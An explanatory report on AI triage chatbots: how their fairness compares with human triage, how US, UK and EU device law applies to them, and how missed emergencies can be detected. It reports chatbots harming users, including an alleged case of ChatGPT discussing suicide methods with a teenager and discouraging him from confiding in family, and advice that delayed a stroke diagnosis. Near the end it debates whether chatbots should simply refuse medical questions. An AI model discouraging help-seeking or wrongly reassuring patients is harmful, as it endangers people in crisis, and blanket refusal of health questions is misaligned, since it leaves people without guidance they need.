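Triage assistants should be compared with existing care, which has its own delays and biases, such as the under-triage of women with heart attacks. An assistant that occasionally under-triaged women could still be an improvement for them if the staff they would otherwise see did so more often. Most audits that use counterfactual pairs (cases that differ only in a trait such as the patient's sex) do not give the same pairs to triage nurses, so they cannot show whether the model or the nurses are fairer.

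A comparison should include the error rate in each group as well as the difference between groups. The table uses invented rates of missed emergencies for staff and two possible assistants.

| | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2.0 |
| Cautiously fair assistant | 12% | 12% | 0 points | 1.0 |
| More accurate assistant | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 |

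The assistant in the middle row removes the disparity by treating both groups worse, including the one it was meant to help. The assistant in the last row prevents the most harm in both groups. It reduces the difference between them from five points to four, but an emergency is now three times as likely to be missed in group B as in group A, up from twice as likely. A hospital could truthfully report that this assistant had narrowed the gap, measured as a difference, or widened it, measured as a ratio.

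A health service could measure an assistant's real effect on these gaps by introducing it in some areas before others. It would record what happened to patients in both sets of areas, including people who never opened the assistant, and compare missed emergencies by income, ethnicity and age. A study of users alone would leave out anyone who could not get past the first screen.

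## Who checks these tools, and what do the rules require?

Medical device law in the United States, Britain and the European Union covers products according to what their makers intend them to do. A hospital that offers patients a triage assistant may therefore have to show a regulator that the assistant is safe, while a company whose general chatbot answers the same questions often does not. The central legal question is how to establish the intended purpose of a chatbot that will discuss almost anything.

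### What a disclaimer is worth

In US law, medical devices include products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that it may still be a device, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, can also consider a product's design and what the maker knows about its use. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbots about their health, so Martin and Peile conclude that releasing ChatGPT Health without guardrails against self-diagnosis amounts to intending that use.

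The last step of that argument is the weakest, because search engine owners also know that people look up symptoms, yet search engines are not treated as medical devices. The argument is stronger for a product named "Health" that reads medical records than for ordinary ChatGPT.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) makes a similar distinction. Its *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) says that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model developed, adapted or promoted for medical purposes probably is one.

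This test is hard to apply to advice. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records a February 2026 discussion among regulators, clinicians, companies and patient representatives. They saw "walk 10,000 steps a day" as lifestyle advice for most people, but possibly as medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. They thought telling a user "you have this disease" would probably make a chatbot a medical device, but "you may have this disease" probably would not. Yet the document also explains that for lay users, even an indicative diagnosis may count as a direct one. Chatbots nearly always hedge, so a rule based on the word "may" would exempt almost all of them.

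The participants also felt that a disclaimer was not enough and that regulators should look at what a product does and the risks it poses. The document is not MHRA policy.

### The United States

Congress has excluded decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, support a health professional, and let that professional check the basis for each recommendation. A chatbot that advises patients fails the third condition, so the exclusion does not cover it.

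The FDA may still not regulate it. The agency publishes a list of software that may meet the definition of a device but that it does not actively police because it considers the risk low. The list includes software that gives users a questionnaire about symptoms and recommends a type of health care facility, which describes a protocol-based symptom checker. The entry does not mention chatbots, and the newest dated item on the list is from 2016. A developer could argue that a chatbot does the same job, and the FDA could reply that an open conversation is riskier than a fixed questionnaire.

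According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA still regulates software that helps professionals make time-critical decisions. A program that warns an emergency physician about a patient's possible stroke can therefore face more scrutiny than a questionnaire that tells the same patient at home, with no physician involved, whether to go to hospital.

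A separate FDA policy relaxes oversight of low-risk "general wellness" products, such as fitness trackers. Companies that want to rely on it should avoid features that imply diagnosis or medical management, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. A triage chatbot would have difficulty presenting itself as a wellness product because it tells people how soon to see a doctor.

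In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The approach it outlines would rank each function by how strongly it directs the user and how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care would count as directing action, while a score for future heart risk would not. The FDA is also asking whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a tool any less directive.

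Reassurance is the hardest case for this scheme. A chatbot that says "This is probably a tension headache" isn't directing anyone to do anything, but it can keep a person with a brain bleed at home. Such advice would need a high score for potential harm to get the scrutiny it deserves. The FDA recognises that patients may not notice errors, so it may want tighter controls on tools for patients, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

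The paper compares testing to the way doctors qualify. A device would first pass benchmarks, like board exams, and then show that it works on real or simulated patients, possibly in a randomised trial. Since the format of the question can change the measured under-triage rate, a pass mark would mean little unless the FDA also specified the format.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a basis for discussion and changes no policy, according to the paper's page. Comments closed on 19 October. The law firm Covington says in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years. It also points out that the FDA paper does not address which chatbots are devices.

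### The United Kingdom

British law sorts medical devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most Class I products declare that they comply, without an outside assessment. In September 2026 an independent commission set up by the MHRA reported that many AI products reach the market this way. As a result, regulators know little about their risks and benefits, according to the trade news site HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

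The commission proposed a clearer definition of a device, fines for makers that break the rules, and better reporting of incidents through the Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected harm from medicines and devices. It also wants regulators to treat health equity as a critical part of safety and performance. A triage tool could then fail an assessment for missing more emergencies in one group than in others, even if its average performance was good. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) adds that the public should be able to look up safety information about each device. The government has not yet responded to these recommendations.

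Pye (2026) reported in January, in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, that OpenAI had held back ChatGPT Health from the UK and the EU while it worked through additional compliance measures. British users can still describe their symptoms to ordinary ChatGPT, so the rules have delayed only the version with a separate space for health conversations.

### The European Union

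The EU has two sets of rules. One, the Medical Device Regulation, puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An outside body must assess the product before sale, and the maker must report serious incidents afterwards. As in Britain, whether the regulation applies depends largely on the purpose the maker states for the software.

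The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those for triaging emergency patients. That description clearly fits software that sorts people in an emergency department, but it is less certain that it fits a chatbot that advises someone at home about going there.

The duties on high-risk systems have not started. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A triage tool that is also a medical device could plausibly come under either date. Makers will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and arrange human oversight. Where appropriate, their instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

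That last duty comes closest to requiring the error rates for each group that a fair comparison needs. Makers have often lacked the data to calculate them, because EU privacy law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity. The amending law also extends the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay does not affect the separate rule that companies must tell people when they are talking to an AI system, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

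| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Depends on risk; FDA does not enforce it for symptom questionnaires on its list | Depends on class; makers of most Class I devices assess themselves | Outside assessment from class IIa upwards |
| Results by population group | No settled policy for generative AI | Commission wants equity to count as part of safety | AI Act duty from December 2027 or August 2028 |
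| Monitoring after release | FDA is considering repeat tests, clinician review of samples and checks for declining performance | Required for devices; commission wants it to be continuous | Required for devices; AI Act adds duties later |
| Mostly outside the rules | Products without a medical purpose, and those the FDA does not police | General chatbots without medical claims | General chatbots without a medical purpose |

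### When a hospital builds on a supplier's platform

Organisations that build their own assistants usually start from someone else's model. Microsoft's terms make the customer the legal manufacturer of any medical device built on its platform. Covington reports that, under the approach in the FDA's discussion paper, the maker of the finished device would have to evaluate it, whatever testing the model's developer had done. Under the AI Act, an organisation that turns a general system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties.

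Testing the finished product makes sense because the hospital can change the advice through the instructions it writes, the documents it picks and its choice of which questions reach the scripted symptom checker. But a hospital cannot see inside the model, and the supplier may update it without much warning. The FDA is asking how contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect such updates. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models, which device makers could cite in their own applications.

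*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate them. This is fair for the model itself, but no developer can know that a particular hospital's leaflet is out of date or that its advice line closes at six. The British commission proposes that contracts state which side controls each risk, so that frontline staff are not left responsible for any that are unassigned.

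Before launch, a hospital or insurer would need to check at least these things:

- the under-triage rate on emergencies, in the finished assistant and not just the model
- the same rate in each language its patients use, and with misspelt and informal messages
- whether the services, opening hours and telephone numbers it recommends are correct
- what happens to a user whom the safeguards block
- which changes by the supplier should trigger a new round of tests

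### How missed emergencies come to light

A patient who is wrongly reassured by a chatbot may arrive at hospital a day later, and staff there have no reason to ask about the chatbot. If the product is not a medical device, British law also does not require its maker to monitor it after release. Participants in the MHRA workshop suggested that outside clinicians could act as "smoke detectors", since lay users may not recognise when a product strays from its purpose.

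Reviewing a sample of conversations, one of the FDA's ideas, would catch few missed emergencies unless the reviewers chose the sample carefully. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month, 50 of them concern a life-threatening illness, and it misses five of those 50. Clinicians who read 200 random conversations a month would find one of the missed emergencies about once every ten months.

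A hospital can check its triage assistant's advice by matching conversations with its own records. For example, it could look for patients who were advised to stay at home but were in intensive care within a week. The company behind a general chatbot usually cannot do this, because it does not know what happened to its users afterwards.

Few published cases describe harm from chatbots' health advice, and they cannot show how common it is. Saenger and colleagues describe one in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (2024). A patient relied on the chatbot's mistaken assessment of symptoms, which delayed treatment for an interrupted blood supply to the brain that can warn of a stroke.

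In another case, from the *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* (2025), a 60-year-old man consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet and then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He was in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations before doctors identified bromide poisoning. They never saw his conversation, so they could not tell exactly what the chatbot had advised.

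The best-known lawsuit about a chatbot's response to a person in danger is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025. The parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to seek help. The conversations went on for months, unlike a test with a single message, but the company's defence raises a concern that also applies to triage. Urging someone to get help may not be enough if the rest of the conversation discourages them from doing so.

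AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, so a patient who wants compensation also has to identify a developer, a clinician or the organisation that deployed the tool to sue. The commission wants the government to ensure that patients can get redress when AI contributes to poor care.

### Utah's staged supervision

One alternative to a single approval is to release a tool under close supervision, then relax the supervision gradually. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). The AI can choose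 only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

The British commission recommends something similar, which it compares to learner drivers' L-plates. The FDA already has a pilot, TEMPO, that lets companies collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant is Limbic, which makes the referral chatbot used in NHS Talking Therapies. Limbic is taking part with an AI voice agent for cognitive behavioural therapy.

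Utah's numbers would be too small for triage. Most mistakes with acne cream are slow to cause harm and easy to reverse, and a mistake that affects 1% of patients would appear about five times in the first 500. If only 0.5% of triage users have a life-threatening emergency, 500 users would include two or three. An assistant that misses 10% of emergencies would then have a 78% chance of missing none among those 500 users and moving to the next stage.

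A triage pilot should therefore count emergencies instead of patients. If an assistant caught 59 emergencies in a row, reviewers could be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 5%. At the same 0.5% rate, a pilot would need about 11,800 users to include 59 emergencies.

The timing of the review matters too. A physician can approve an acne prescription the next morning, but someone with chest pain needs an answer immediately. One solution would be to let the assistant send people to hospital without approval, but have a nurse check any advice to stay at home when the message contains a possible red flag. Supervisors could relax the nurse check as the evidence built up. This arrangement would not reduce unnecessary visits, and it would need nurses on duty at night, when many people turn to chatbots.

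### Stricter rules or easier access

The main arguments for stricter rules are that even a low error rate can affect many people when hundreds of millions ask for advice, and that patients cannot check it as a doctor could. Martin and Peile argue that poorer users also have a financial reason to accept false reassurance. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, has added consumer use of chatbots for health to its list of hazards, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*.

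The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which wants lighter rules, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It names underserved communities among those who could benefit. The Chamber represents device makers and model developers, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its point about access is still serious, because some people who use chatbots would otherwise get no advice. However, the Oxford trial found no clear improvement in people's choice of care, so nobody yet knows how much a delay would harm patients.

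Strict rules for only some products could also backfire. Participants in the MHRA workshop worried that if regulated tools refuse to go beyond what their makers have tested, patients will switch to general chatbots that answer everything. They recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would remove the unfair competition, but a chatbot that refused to discuss chest pain would miss the chance to send someone to hospital. People would also switch to another chatbot that didn't refuse.

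A more workable rule would base a company's duties on what its chatbot does and how many people use it, whatever the company says the chatbot is for. A company whose chatbot answers symptom questions from millions of people could be required to publish its under-triage rate by language and population group, repeat the test after each major update, and give independent researchers access to anonymised conversations. A company of that size could easily afford this, but a clinic with a few hundred users might not be able to. Regulators would still have to decide what under-triage rate is acceptable.
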